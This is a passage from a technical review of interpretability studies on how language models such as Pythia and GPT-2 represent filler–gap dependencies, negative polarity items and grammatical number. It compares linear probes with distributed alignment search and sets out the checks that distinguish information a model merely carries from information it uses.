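| New construction, other animacy | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 6.8 |

At the verb, a direction keeps 94% of its effect on a construction it was not trained on, while at the filler it keeps about half. In Pythia-6.9B, the figures are 97% and 41%.

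Changing animacy reduces the direction's effect more than changing the construction does at every position except "the", where the two reductions are about the same. This is odd if the direction represents a filler in the abstract, because animacy plays no part in the usual account of the dependency. Boguraev and colleagues compare it to the "lexical boost" in psycholinguistics, where hearing one sentence makes a similar one easier to process, especially if the two share words. A more deflationary reading is that changing animacy also changes the words, replacing "who" with "what" in most constructions and often "him" with "it" in the output. When only animacy changes within a familiar construction, the direction loses 71% of its effect at the filler, where the words themselves dominate the activation, and 39% at the verb, where the output words matter more. So what DAS learned was only partly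 tied to particular words.

Boguraev and colleagues then asked which similarities between constructions help transfer. They coded each construction for the type of filler, whether the auxiliary comes before the subject ("did the man"), the kind of phrase the construction is embedded in, and whether the speaker fronts the phrase by choice, such as for emphasis. In Pythia-1.4B, constructions embedded in the same kind of phrase transferred better at all four positions, with an estimated advantage of about 4.1 at the verb in the regression. Sharing a filler type helped significantly only at the filler and at "the", which again suggests that early positions depend more on the specific words.

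Transfer across clause boundaries was more limited. When Boguraev and colleagues tested directions taken from one-clause sentences in two-clause sentences, the effect was strong up to the first noun. This is unsurprising, since "I know who the nurse" could begin either kind of sentence. The effect fell at the first verb ("said"), stayed weak for the next words and partly recovered at the second verb, where the gap can occur. A direction that encoded a filler still without its gap should have kept working in between.

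### Frequent and rare constructions

Some constructions transferred more to others than others transferred to them. To measure this, Boguraev and colleagues built a network of constructions, with an arrow from one to another wherever transfer exceeded a threshold, and counted each construction's incoming and outgoing arrows over a range of thresholds. Pseudo-clefts received particularly strong transfer from other constructions.

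Boguraev and colleagues suspected that frequency explained the differences in transfer between constructions. In a corpus of 16,622 sentences they found 504 relative clauses, 308 embedded questions, 82 main-clause questions, 20 clefts, 6 pseudo-clefts and 6 topicalisations. Rarer constructions did tend to receive more transfer, and more frequent ones tended weakly to give more. They propose that common constructions occur often enough for a model to develop a mechanism for them, which it then reuses for similar rare ones. But relative clauses, the most frequent, gave little transfer, and topicalisation, one of the rarest, received little. They attribute both exceptions to how little these constructions resemble the others. That is plausible, but with only seven constructions, an explanation that can draw on both frequency and similarity will fit many patterns.

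*Filling in the Mechanisms* tested the frequency account on a model that had learned from far less text. The model has the architecture of the smallest GPT-2 and learned from about 100 million words, roughly what an English-speaking child hears by the age of 12. The experiment used main-clause questions, which are common in speech to children, and topicalisation, which is almost absent from it. At the end of one pass through the training text, *Filling in the Mechanisms* reports these log odds-ratios:

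| Direction trained on | Tested on questions | Tested on topicalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10.56 | 6.21 |
| Topicalisation | 7.82 | 9.79 |

Transfer between questions and topicalisation was substantial in both directions, even though their fillers differ ("who" versus "the author"). The frequency account predicts stronger transfer from questions to topicalisation, but transfer was stronger from topicalisation to questions. This difference also appeared when averaged over training (0.57), but results from longer training were inconclusive. As in the larger Pythia models, transfer was stronger when animacy matched, here by 0.67.

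The effect for questions grew from about 0.8 after one million training tokens to about 3 after ten million, and effects passed 8 only after about 50 million. Children show some sensitivity to these dependencies at 18 months, and ten million words is an estimate of what a child has heard by age two to five, so the model appears to need much more input than a child does. This comparison assumes that the strength of a DAS effect measures knowledge, which is questionable because the effect also depends on how sensitive the later layers are. DAS produced only small effects in the barely trained model, so the search alone doesn't explain the larger effects later in training. However, the experiment had no control task and no probe to compare with DAS, and its test sentences recombined the same 50 nouns and 30 verbs as its training sentences.

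### Three attention heads

A shared direction in the residual stream doesn't show which parts of the model produced it, because the model could process two constructions with different attention heads and still produce similar activations. To find these parts, Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, performed full swaps on the output of single attention heads, attention layers and feed-forward layers, as well as on the residual stream. They used the same seven constructions but drew the words from a vocabulary of 4,275 and allowed several output words per construction, such as "her", "him" and "them".

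In Pythia-1B, heads 7.5, 7.6 and 9.2 stood out in all seven constructions (7.5 is head 5 in layer 7, counting from zero). Feed-forward layers first process the filler at its own position. The heads then move the information to the verb, where the effect of swapping the residual stream rises sharply around layer 7, and later feed-forward layers turn it into a prediction. Twenty naturally occurring sentences with embedded questions showed the same pattern, but a control task of similar length, completing "Paris is the capital of", showed a different one. Kumon and Yanaka also found a small set of shared heads in larger Pythia models and in two sizes of Gemma 3.

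To check that the heads matter beyond the study's own sentences, they multiplied the heads' outputs by a constant and ran Pythia-1B on BLiMP. Amplifying the heads improved accuracy on the filler–gap phenomena, or left it unchanged where it was already near the maximum. It also improved accuracy on other phenomena, including reflexives, NPIs and agreement across a distractor, so the heads may carry information about structure in general and not only about fillers. This fits poorly with the interpretation that one direction through these heads represents "filler present", but a head can carry more than one direction, so one of them could still represent it.

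Training history gives some support to the frequency account. For embedded questions, the effect of swapping the residual stream was close to its final level by step 4,000. For pseudo-clefts, which are about 50 times rarer in Boguraev and colleagues' counts, the effect was still below its final level at step 10,000. Both constructions ended up with the same heads.

### No shared mechanism for negative polarity items

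Kumon and Yanaka ran the same analysis on NPIs in eight licensing contexts, including negation ("No/The patient have liked" → "any/some"), conditionals ("if/while the guest eats"), questions, superlatives and "only". An influential theory holds that in all these contexts, a claim about a group carries over to any smaller group within it. "No student left" implies "No tall student left", whereas "Some student left" does not imply "Some tall student left". Earlier research had concluded from probes that a small LSTM used this property to handle NPIs uniformly.

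Pythia-1B processed the various contexts that license negative polarity items (NPIs) differently. With negation, attention moved the relevant information to the end of the sentence in earlier layers than in other contexts. For conditionals and superlatives, the model used different attention and feed-forward layers at the final token. Kumon and Yanaka suggest that this is because licensing an NPI depends on meaning as well as structure, and the meanings of "no", "if" and "fastest" have little in common.

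In CausalGym, Arora and colleagues trained and tested each DAS direction within one template, so the high NPI scores of 12 or more for "No" and "The" are compatible with a direction that works only for those two words. Full swaps don't show whether there is a common NPI direction, since different heads could write the same direction into the residual stream. A direct test would train DAS on "no" and evaluate it on "if", but Kumon and Yanaka report DAS experiments only for filler–gap constructions.

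### New words and new templates

Those DAS experiments used two test sets. One had the same vocabulary and template as the training sentences, and the other had an entirely different vocabulary and a new template. As in the leave-one-out experiment of Boguraev and colleagues, the direction was learned from the other six constructions, so the construction was also new in both test sets.

In the residual stream of Pythia-1B, the DAS directions did not generalise to the new words and template, while full swaps gave much the same pattern on both test sets. On the output of whole attention layers, DAS was weaker than the full swap even with familiar words, especially in the early and middle layers. On single heads, DAS did better and its results resembled those of full swaps, but it showed smaller effects on the new sentences and put somewhat too much weight on late layers. Kumon and Yanaka present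 the comparison as heat maps without averages, so the size of the drop is hard to state. They ran each experiment once, but got largely the same results with other learning rates and with both shorter and longer training.

DAS may work better on single heads than on the residual stream because a head's output contains fewer unrelated differences for DAS to pick up and gives it fewer unrelated ways to change the model's output. A head in Pythia-1B outputs 256 numbers, while the residual stream has 2,048 and holds everything the model has computed so far at that position. Kumon and Yanaka don't test this explanation.

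A full swap has no trained parameters. It copies whatever activation the source sentence produces, so it can't overfit, and it will work as well on new sentences as on old ones if the model handles both the same way. This makes it a useful check, because if the full swap had failed too, the new sentences might simply have been too hard for the model. But its success on new words shows only that the filler information is somewhere in the vector. A full swap can't isolate the filler feature within that vector, which was the purpose of DAS.

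### Do the results conflict?

Boguraev and colleagues conclude that filler–gap constructions share a mechanism. Kumon and Yanaka agree, but the two groups disagree about whether DAS reliably finds it. Their experiments are compatible because Boguraev and colleagues changed the construction but still used familiar words, whereas Kumon and Yanaka also changed the words and the template.

The earlier work's closest test of new vocabulary is the change of animacy. Kumon and Yanaka object that this test isn't strict because some output words stay the same. For instance, a full stop still marks the gap after "what". Even so, this mild change reduced the direction's effect by 39% at the verb and 71% at the filler. A complete change of vocabulary and template could well reduce it much more, so the two sets of results seem to differ only in degree.

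It is unclear which change made the results worse. The new template alters the sentence around the dependency, the new nouns and verbs alter the activations, and any new output words alter what the later layers have to produce. Testing these changes one at a time would help. More varied training data should make a direction more general, and Kumon and Yanaka used more varied data than Boguraev and colleagues did. But they kept the training set at 200 sentence pairs, which now had to cover six constructions, a large vocabulary and several output words. DAS may have overfitted because there were too few examples of each, and a larger training set would test this. The models also differ in size, since Pythia-1B is smaller than any model Boguraev and colleagues used.

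Kumon and Yanaka tested no probe on the new sentences, which is the most important omission for this report's comparison. A probe also has fitted parameters, so it could overfit too. To first order, any direction $a$ has the effect $(g' \cdot a)(a \cdot \delta')$ on a new pair, which suggests how the results for a probe and DAS might differ. New input words change $\delta'$, which would affect a probe fitted to the old words as it would DAS. New output words change $g'$, but only DAS fitted its direction to the old $g$. If a probe generalized much better than DAS, this would suggest that the new output words caused the problem. If both failed, it would be more likely that the model has no single direction for fillers that works across vocabularies.

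### Coordination islands

Islands are parts of a sentence that a filler can't normally move out of. One kind is a pair of verb phrases joined by "and". Most speakers dislike "I know what she baked cookies and won", where "what" is the object of "won" only. But "I know what she looked down and saw" has the same form and sounds fine. *Causal Drawbridges* (Boguraev and Mahowald, 2026) uses this contrast to test whether a DAS direction for fillers follows a model's own judgement.

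They took 33 such verb phrases from a study in which people had rated their acceptability from 1 to 7. For each, they measured how strongly a model links "what" to a gap. Write $S(y \mid x)$ for the surprisal of the next word $y$ after the text $x$, which is $-\log p(y \mid x)$. The measure, called wh-licensing, is

$$\big(S(\text{the} \mid \text{that}) - S(\text{the} \mid \text{what})\big)\cdot(-1) \;-\; \big(S(\text{stop} \mid \text{what}) - S(\text{stop} \mid \text{that})\big)$$

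where "what" and "that" stand for the two versions of the sentence. Rearranging the terms shows that this is the log odds-ratio from the earlier sections, for an intervention that replaces the entire base sentence with the source. GPT-2 scores 6.75 on "looked down and saw", which people rated 6.29, and 0.83 on "baked cookies and won", which they rated 2.16. Across 25 models from 70 million to 9 billion parameters, the correlation with human ratings was between 0.54 and 0.80.

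Boguraev and Mahowald then trained DAS on ordinary questions ("I saw what/that she got") in three small models and applied the directions to the joined verb phrases. The directions had more effect in phrases where a model linked "what" to a gap more strongly, and the correlation was high at every position. This correlation is better evidence than a large effect would be, because a direction that turned any trace of "what" into a full stop should work about equally well on both kinds of phrase. In CausalGym, DAS produced a large effect on a dependency that the model could barely handle, but its training and test sentences came from the same template.

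Their control also differs from CausalGym's, which uses "dog" and "give". They trained a second direction on the same pairs with the target words exchanged, so that inserting the value from the "what" sentence should make "the" more likely, and subtracted its effect. In the first-order approximation, the largest effect DAS can reach is $(|g||\delta| + g\cdot\delta)/2$ with the correct targets and $(|g||\delta| - g\cdot\delta)/2$ with exchanged targets. The difference is $g \cdot \delta$, the effect of a full swap. On the training sentences, this control should therefore remove everything DAS gains from its search. In the three-coordinate example, both directions would have an effect of 4 and the difference would be zero. The "dog" and "give" control is stricter, since by the same approximation it leaves only half the effect of a full swap, even for a direction the model uses.

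In a further experiment, Boguraev and Mahowald looked for the direction, which they call a drawbridge, that blocks or permits the gap. They trained DAS on swaps from acceptable phrases into unacceptable ones and tested it on held-out phrases. Phrases of intermediate acceptability tended to fall between the two along this direction, although training had used only the extremes. They then ran 100,000 snippets of books through GPT-2 and sorted them by their position along the direction at the word "and". The word tended to link successive events at one end ("crept up and stolen") and to list things at the other ("meat and bread").

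The direction may not represent extraction itself. It already had some effect at the first verb, before "and" appears. A classifier given only standard word vectors for the first verb phrase, and no activations from the model, correctly sorted all 16 training phrases when tested on each in turn. "Looked down" and "baked cookies" differ in meaning and in whether the verb takes an object, and the drawbridge direction may reflect such differences. Boguraev and Mahowald say they can't rule this out. The classifier is their only probe-like comparison, and it doesn't provide a direction that one could swap in the model. The held-out phrases contain new verbs, but the rest of the template stays the same.

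### Seven languages

Testing a direction in another language changes nearly all the words at once. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* tested DAS directions for fillers across English, French, Italian, German, Dutch, Russian and Bulgarian in four models with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters. In every model and at every position tested, a direction from one language had a significantly larger effect on the other languages than on two controls. German and Dutch are useful tests because the verb comes last in the embedded clause. After "Ich weiß, was sie" ("I know what she"), the next word is "sah" ("saw") rather than a full stop, so a direction that only promotes full stops should fail there. However, the results are averaged over languages, with no separate figures for pairs that include German or Dutch.

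The controls were agreement and pronoun sentences, and filler–gap sentences with arbitrary output words such as "dog" and "give". Unlike Arora and colleagues, the experimenters did not retrain DAS for the arbitrary words. They only checked that a direction trained on the real output words had little effect on the arbitrary ones. This shows that the direction is specific, but not how large an effect DAS could have produced if it had been trained for the arbitrary words.

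*Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* reports a more revealing test, which uses new but grammatical output words. For English fillers, the test replaces "the" and the full stop with "a" and a comma. For agreement, it replaces "is" and "are" with "has" and "have". The paper compares the transfer between languages with the arbitrary-word control at three positions in each of the four models. Transfer was significantly stronger than the control in all 12 comparisons for agreement but in only 4 of 12 for fillers.

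Part of the difference may be statistical. There were 12 languages for agreement and only 7 for fillers, and each score is a fraction of the effect within that language, which was especially large for fillers. The result would also be expected if DAS had tuned its filler directions to the output words. CausalGym's results hint at this too, since DAS kept most of its effect on number after the control for arbitrary words but lost most of it on the simplest filler–gap task.

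Transfer was stronger between languages with similar grammars. At the verb, an increase of one standard deviation in grammatical distance lowered the log odds-ratio by about 1.0. The experimenters take this as evidence that the directions do more than match words with their translations. The evidence is weak because, by their own measurements, languages with similar grammars also share more cognates and tokens. Frequency again explained little. For mGPT, one of the models, the amount of training text in a language correlated only weakly with how well that language's filler direction worked in other languages (0.36) and not at all with how well other languages' directions worked in that language (−0.06). Neither figure is reliable with only seven languages.

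None of these transfer experiments included a probe's direction, so CausalGym is the only one of the studies to compare the two methods on fillers, and it used familiar words in familiar templates. Researchers could fill this gap with little extra work by fitting a probe and a difference-in-means direction to the activations already recorded for embedded questions, then swapping activations along those directions in pseudo-clefts, in sentences with new vocabulary and in German. DAS would very likely have the larger effect on the original sentences, but it is unknown whether it would also do so on the new ones.

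## What a mismatch between the two directions implies

A probe and DAS can return different directions for the same feature for several reasons. The activation may contain information that the later layers don't use. The later layers may use the feature, but the probe may have found a filter for reading it instead of the direction along which the model writes it. DAS may have found a way to change the output that plays no part in the model's normal processing. A single direction may also be insufficient, because the model spreads the feature over several dimensions, stores it more than once or encodes it non-linearly. Several of these explanations can be true at one site. Distinguishing them takes other experiments, because the angle between the directions is consistent with any of them.

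### Information that the model ignores

If the later layers don't use a feature at some site, a probe may still decode it there, but swapping the site's full activation between two sentences that differ only in that feature should not change the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports a similar case in vision transformers that count objects. In the final layer, probes could decode the count from activations at the objects' positions, yet patching those positions no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, patching the same positions flipped the answer even though probes recovered little about the count, so poor probe accuracy doesn't prove that a site is unimportant.

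*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) studied transformers with two layers and one attention head, trained on nested brackets such as ([{}]). To choose the right closing bracket, a model needs the type of the last bracket still open, but not the depth (how many brackets are open) or the distance between two brackets in the tree. Linear probes could still partly recover both. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth and 0.35 with the true distance.

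Deleting the depth direction had no effect on accuracy in four harder versions of the task. For distance, Sharma and colleagues deleted subspaces of increasing size from a model with 64 dimensions and compared the damage with that from random subspaces:

| Dimensions deleted | 2 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost, probe's subspace (points) | 0 | 1.5 | 32 | 46 |
| Accuracy lost, random subspace (points) | 20 | 49 | 63 | 75 |

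By contrast, preventing a closing bracket from attending to its partner lowered accuracy by 97 points in the harder versions, while blocking a random attention link lowered it by 1.4 points.

Removing the probe's subspace did less damage than removing a random one of the same size. This is good evidence that the model's output doesn't depend much on distance at that point, but it doesn't show that the model never uses distance. When Sharma and colleagues also removed the probe's directions from the queries and keys, which determine where attention goes, the share of attention on the correct bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89 from its normal value of close to 1. They fitted their probes to the last layer's output, after attention had already selected the bracket, so removing the directions there may have come too late to matter. However, they report no random comparison for the queries and keys,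 so general damage could explain part of the drop.

Sharma and colleagues also trained four copies of the network on templated agreement sentences with up to three distractors. All four chose the right verb form more than 99% of the time, and a probe recovered the subject's number with at least 99% accuracy. Blocking attention from the verb position to the subject in the second layer reduced verb accuracy to chance in three copies. In the fourth, they had to block it in both layers. They count this as another case of information that is readable but unnecessary, though they do not report deleting the number direction. A model that chooses the right verb form regardless of distractors must use the subject's number somewhere. The experiment shows how number reaches the verb, but not whether the probe's direction is part of that route.

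### A filter instead of the written direction

If the model uses the feature and the probe has found a filter, the full swap should work, and so should a swap along the difference-in-means direction or the direction of a more heavily penalised probe. The birth-year experiment showed this pattern. A filter can also be partly effective, because the later layers may use only some of its components.

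*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) separates these components for a truthfulness probe. Deleting the probe's whole direction changed the model's answer on 18.1% of statements. The experimenters then used a sparse autoencoder to look for individual features behind this effect. Deleting the 16 features most closely aligned with the probe changed 6.8% of answers. Deleting 16 that were both aligned with it and important according to the model's gradient changed 12.1%, while deleting random features changed 0.7%. The features most similar to the probe's direction therefore did not account for most of its effect. Repeating the analysis on a filler probe could show whether it contains a small effective part that its other components obscure.

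### A lever that the model does not normally pull

A DAS direction is suspect if its effect is much larger than the effect of swapping the full activation, if DAS can move arbitrary words just as easily, or if the direction fails on new vocabulary. One can also check whether the altered activation resembles any that the model produces by itself.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows why an altered activation often falls outside the range of natural ones. If the activations of plural sentences fill a disc of radius 1, combining the first coordinate of one plural activation, (1, 0), with the second coordinate of another, (0, 1), gives (1, 1). That point is 1.41 from the centre and outside the disc, even though both coordinates come from plural sentences. Grant and colleagues measured this divergence for difference-in-means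 interventions, sparse autoencoders and Boundless DAS. In all three, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than natural samples were from each other.

Leaving the natural range is therefore not a fault specific to DAS, and it can be harmless if the deviation doesn't affect later layers. It is a problem if the altered activation triggers a pathway that natural activations never trigger. The model may then produce the expected word for the wrong reason, or change in ways the experiment doesn't measure. Grant and colleagues added a training loss that keeps altered activations close to natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced the deviation without lowering the accuracy of Boundless DAS. The same loss would be a useful test for fillers. If the DAS effect fell to about that of the full swap, the excess probably came from activations the model doesn't normally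 produce.

### Several dimensions or several copies

Jiang (2026) argues in *Refit the Probe* that deleting one direction can't test whether a model needs a feature, because the feature usually remains. Jiang trained small transformers and recurrent networks to track one of three things: whether a string had contained an odd or even number of ones (parity), the result of successive rearrangements of three objects, or the depth of nested brackets. After deleting a probe's direction, Jiang fitted a new probe to what was left. In 58 of 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's.

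For parity and rearrangements, deleting one direction lowered the models' own accuracy by at most 4.9%, which suggested that they hardly used the feature. Jiang then deleted directions repeatedly, as in *Amnesic Probing*, until no linear probe beat chance or 100 of the 128 dimensions were gone. In nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture, this removed 78–98% of the model's above-chance accuracy, while deleting the same number of random directions removed at most 4%. The models therefore depended heavily on information that had seemed irrelevant when only one direction was deleted.

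Jiang explains the failure with an activation that stores the same value twice, $h = (y, y)$, which also shows how a probe and DAS can disagree. Let $y$ be −1 for a singular subject and 1 for a plural one, and let the later layers respond only to the second copy, with gradient $g = (0, 4)$. A probe that uses only the first copy has the direction (1, 0) and is always right, but swapping along that direction turns the base (−1, −1) into (1, −1), which has no effect on the verb. Swapping along the difference-in-means direction, (0.71, 0.71), changes both copies and has an effect of 8, the same as the full swap. The direction with the largest effect, 9.7, is (0.38, 0.92). It lies 67.5° from the probe's direction, even though the model uses the feature and the probe predicts it perfectly. A penalty on large weights would help here because it makes the probe use both copies equally.

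In Jiang's experiments, deleting 32 directions for bracket depth removed 83% of a transformer's above-chance accuracy, compared with 4% for random directions, whereas Sharma and colleagues found no effect from deleting depth. The difference may come from the training tasks. Jiang trained the models to output the depth itself, while Sharma and colleagues trained theirs to predict the next bracket, and a model can use a feature for one task but not another even if probes detect it in both. Sharma and colleagues also don't report refitting a probe after the deletion, so their zero effect may partly reflect depth information that remained.

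The choice of layer can also create a mismatch. In a version of Pythia-160M that Jiang fine-tuned to track bracket depth, the probe was most accurate at the last of the 12 layers (98.8%), but deleting its direction did the most damage four layers earlier (30 points). If researchers took the probe and DAS directions each from the layer where that method worked best, they could be comparing directions from different layers.

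Non-linear coding is harder to establish. If a feature is coded non-linearly, the full swap should work, swaps of small linear subspaces should fail, and a non-linear probe should detect what linear probes can't. One of Jiang's runs suggests such a case. After Jiang deleted 23 directions from the last layer of a small recurrent model, a new linear probe for parity was at chance, but the model still solved the task. Little came after that layer except a normalisation step and the output layer, so the model must have recovered parity from something the linear probes had missed. Searching directly for a non-linear feature raises the earlier dilemma again, because a map flexible enough to find such a feature can also produce one that wasn't there.

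### Grammaticality in activations and in probabilities

A probe can also disagree with the model's output when there is no intervention. In *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, Li and Kim (2026) looked for a direction that separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. They computed a difference-in-means direction from example sentences in linguistics papers and a textbook, then tested it on BLiMP's 67 phenomena. It distinguished the two kinds of sentence on 13% of the phenomena in the smallest Pythia model and on 94% in Qwen3-14B.

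They then tested whether position along this direction or the probability the model assigned to each sentence was better at picking the grammatical sentence from a minimal pair. Depending on the model, the direction's accuracy ranged from 13.4 percentage points below that of probability to 6.9 points above it. The direction did better in larger models. For some phenomena, the direction was more accurate in nearly every model, while for others probability was more accurate.

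When Li and Kim fitted the direction to improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model, so the direction was measuring more than probability. They conclude that grammatical information in the activations doesn't necessarily reach the model's output probabilities.

That may be right, but Li and Kim performed no intervention, and the two measures differ in timing. They read the activation at the final punctuation mark, after the model had processed the whole sentence. A sentence's probability combines predictions the model made before seeing each word. In "These dogs likes to jump", the model can detect the error only after reading "likes", which is too late to lower that word's probability. The model could fully use this information to predict the following words, yet probability might still poorly distinguish the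 sentence from its grammatical counterpart because it also reflects word frequency and plausibility.

DAS can't easily settle this, because it needs a target word and grammaticality doesn't determine one. But one could replace the value along this direction at "likes" with the value from the grammatical sentence, then measure whether the predictions for the following words change. If they didn't change, but swapping the full activation did change them, this direction would be a poor candidate for what the model uses.

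### Checks and what they rule out

| Check | Informative result | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full swap at the same site | The output changes | That the later layers ignore everything that differs between the two activations | Which part of the difference matters |
| Control task, with DAS retrained on arbitrary or exchanged target words | Most of the effect remains after subtracting the control | That the search alone produced the effect | A direction tied to particular input words |
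| New vocabulary and template | The direction still works | That it depends on the training words | A feature that merely accompanies the intended one |
| Refitting a probe after removal | The new probe is at chance | Another linearly readable copy at that site | Copies at other positions and non-linear ones |
| Higher rank, tested on held-out pairs | Extra dimensions add nothing | That the feature needs more linear dimensions | A non-linear feature, or a search that failed |
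| Effect on unrelated outputs | Other predictions barely change | General disruption of the model | A precise but artificial lever |

If the full swap does nothing but DAS has a large effect, DAS has probably combined two unrelated directions, although two effects within the full swap could also have cancelled each other out. A direction's failure on new vocabulary counts against it only if the full swap still works there, because otherwise the model itself may be unable to handle the new sentences. A control task can also penalise a correct DAS direction, as the "dog" and "give" calculation showed.

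Refitting and higher rank both need to be compared with random subspaces of the same size, since deleting or exchanging enough of any activation will change the output. Swapping grammatical number should also leave unrelated outputs unchanged, so it should not affect the choice between "is" and "was" or move probability to words that are not verbs. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* includes a similar check for arithmetic, testing whether swapping one column's carry preserved the other digits of the answer.

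These checks suggest that little of DAS's effect on agreement in CausalGym comes from a direction the model doesn't normally use. For fillers, swapping the full activation changes the model's output, so the model uses something that distinguishes the two sentences. But the control task and the failure on new vocabulary suggest that at least part of DAS's advantage over the probe comes from the search.

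### Does representing a feature require using it?

Researchers often say that a model represents a feature when a probe can read it from the model's activations. As *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes this convention, we say that some units represent the feature "cat" if a classifier reliably detects pictures of cats from their activity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, concludes from a successful probe only that the activations contain information about the feature.

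Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses a map of Toronto to show why representation might require more than carrying information or having causal influence. The map carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but it doesn't represent the ink, because the traveller's navigation doesn't depend on that information. Someone could also soak up spilled milk with the map, but that would use the paper and not its information about streets. Similarly, if DAS has found an artificial lever, moving the activation along that direction has an effect, but not because of the information the direction carries about fillers.

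Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, requires both information and use, and adds a condition about error. Applied to subject number, the conditions are:

1. **Information:** a probe can predict number from the activations.
2. **Use:** reducing this information while leaving other information unchanged makes the model's output worse.
3. **Misrepresentation:** an activation can be wrong about number, so that correcting it improves the output.

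Giulianelli and colleagues came close to testing the last condition when they found that shifting an LSTM's state towards the correct grammatical number improved its choice of verb form.

Harding doesn't expect any one probe to match the way the later layers decode a feature. Each probe represents one way they might decode it, and an intervention reduces the information only if every plausible probe becomes less certain. By this standard, deleting one direction doesn't test whether the model uses the feature if another probe can still read it, and Jiang found that another probe almost always could. A mismatch between one probe and DAS is no reason to deny that a model represents number, because the probe represents only one of many possible ways to decode it.

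The weak point is the word "plausible", because deciding which probes are plausible requires knowing how the later layers decode number, which the experiment was meant to find out. Harding suggests choosing the simplest successful probes that fit the model's architecture, sampling many of them and treating representation as a matter of degree, but leaves the full definition open. Harding also acknowledges that back-up mechanisms create a further difficulty. In Hao and Linzen's experiment, information about number had already spread beyond "author" and "admires", so someone testing only those two positions could wrongly conclude that BERT had not used the information there.

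*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, which Harding wrote with Atticus Geiger and Thomas Icard, starts from causal role. A network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network under an invertible map of its activations, such as the rotation in DAS. Parts of the network then inherit their content from the variables they match. If swapping one coordinate always changes the verb as a change in the subject's number would, that coordinate is a candidate for representing number. DAS is more central here than in Harding's earlier account because a successful swap is direct evidence of the causal role.

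One objection is that this makes representation too easy. Without limits on the map, every network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it, under the mild assumptions of *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept this for their minimal notion of implementation, but deny that every implementation explains what the network does. A good explanation also predicts behaviour on untested inputs. If a child who can tell whether two faces match has learned a general notion of sameness, the child should also be able to tell whether two arrows match. Similarly, a direction for number should work with new nouns. The three also warn that a supervised search such as DAS may find a variable that exists only on the narrow set of inputs used to train it.

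This reply answers much of the objection, but whether a description predicts well is a matter of degree and depends on which new cases matter to the researcher. The paper favors parts that are "native" to how a system works but gives no general test for identifying them. It suggests that linear maps may help and that the right restriction could vary between systems and tasks.

The two accounts can lead to different conclusions about the same experiment. *Parasite Features* describes a pair of dimensions in Llama-3.1 8B that appeared to control the carry in addition. Swaps on these dimensions succeeded, so they are a candidate implementation of the carry in the minimal sense. But the model could add almost as well with them deleted, which counts against use in Harding's sense, provided that no probe could still read the carry from what remained.

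For syntactic features, it seems better to call a direction a representation only if it carries information about the feature and the model uses it. Requiring only information would count bracket depth as represented in a model that may never need it, and requiring only causal influence would count any direction DAS can construct to change the output artificially. Testing on new vocabulary matters under either criterion. If a filler direction stops working when the nouns and verbs change, its information about fillers is tied to the old sentences and can't be used to predict what the model will do with new ones.
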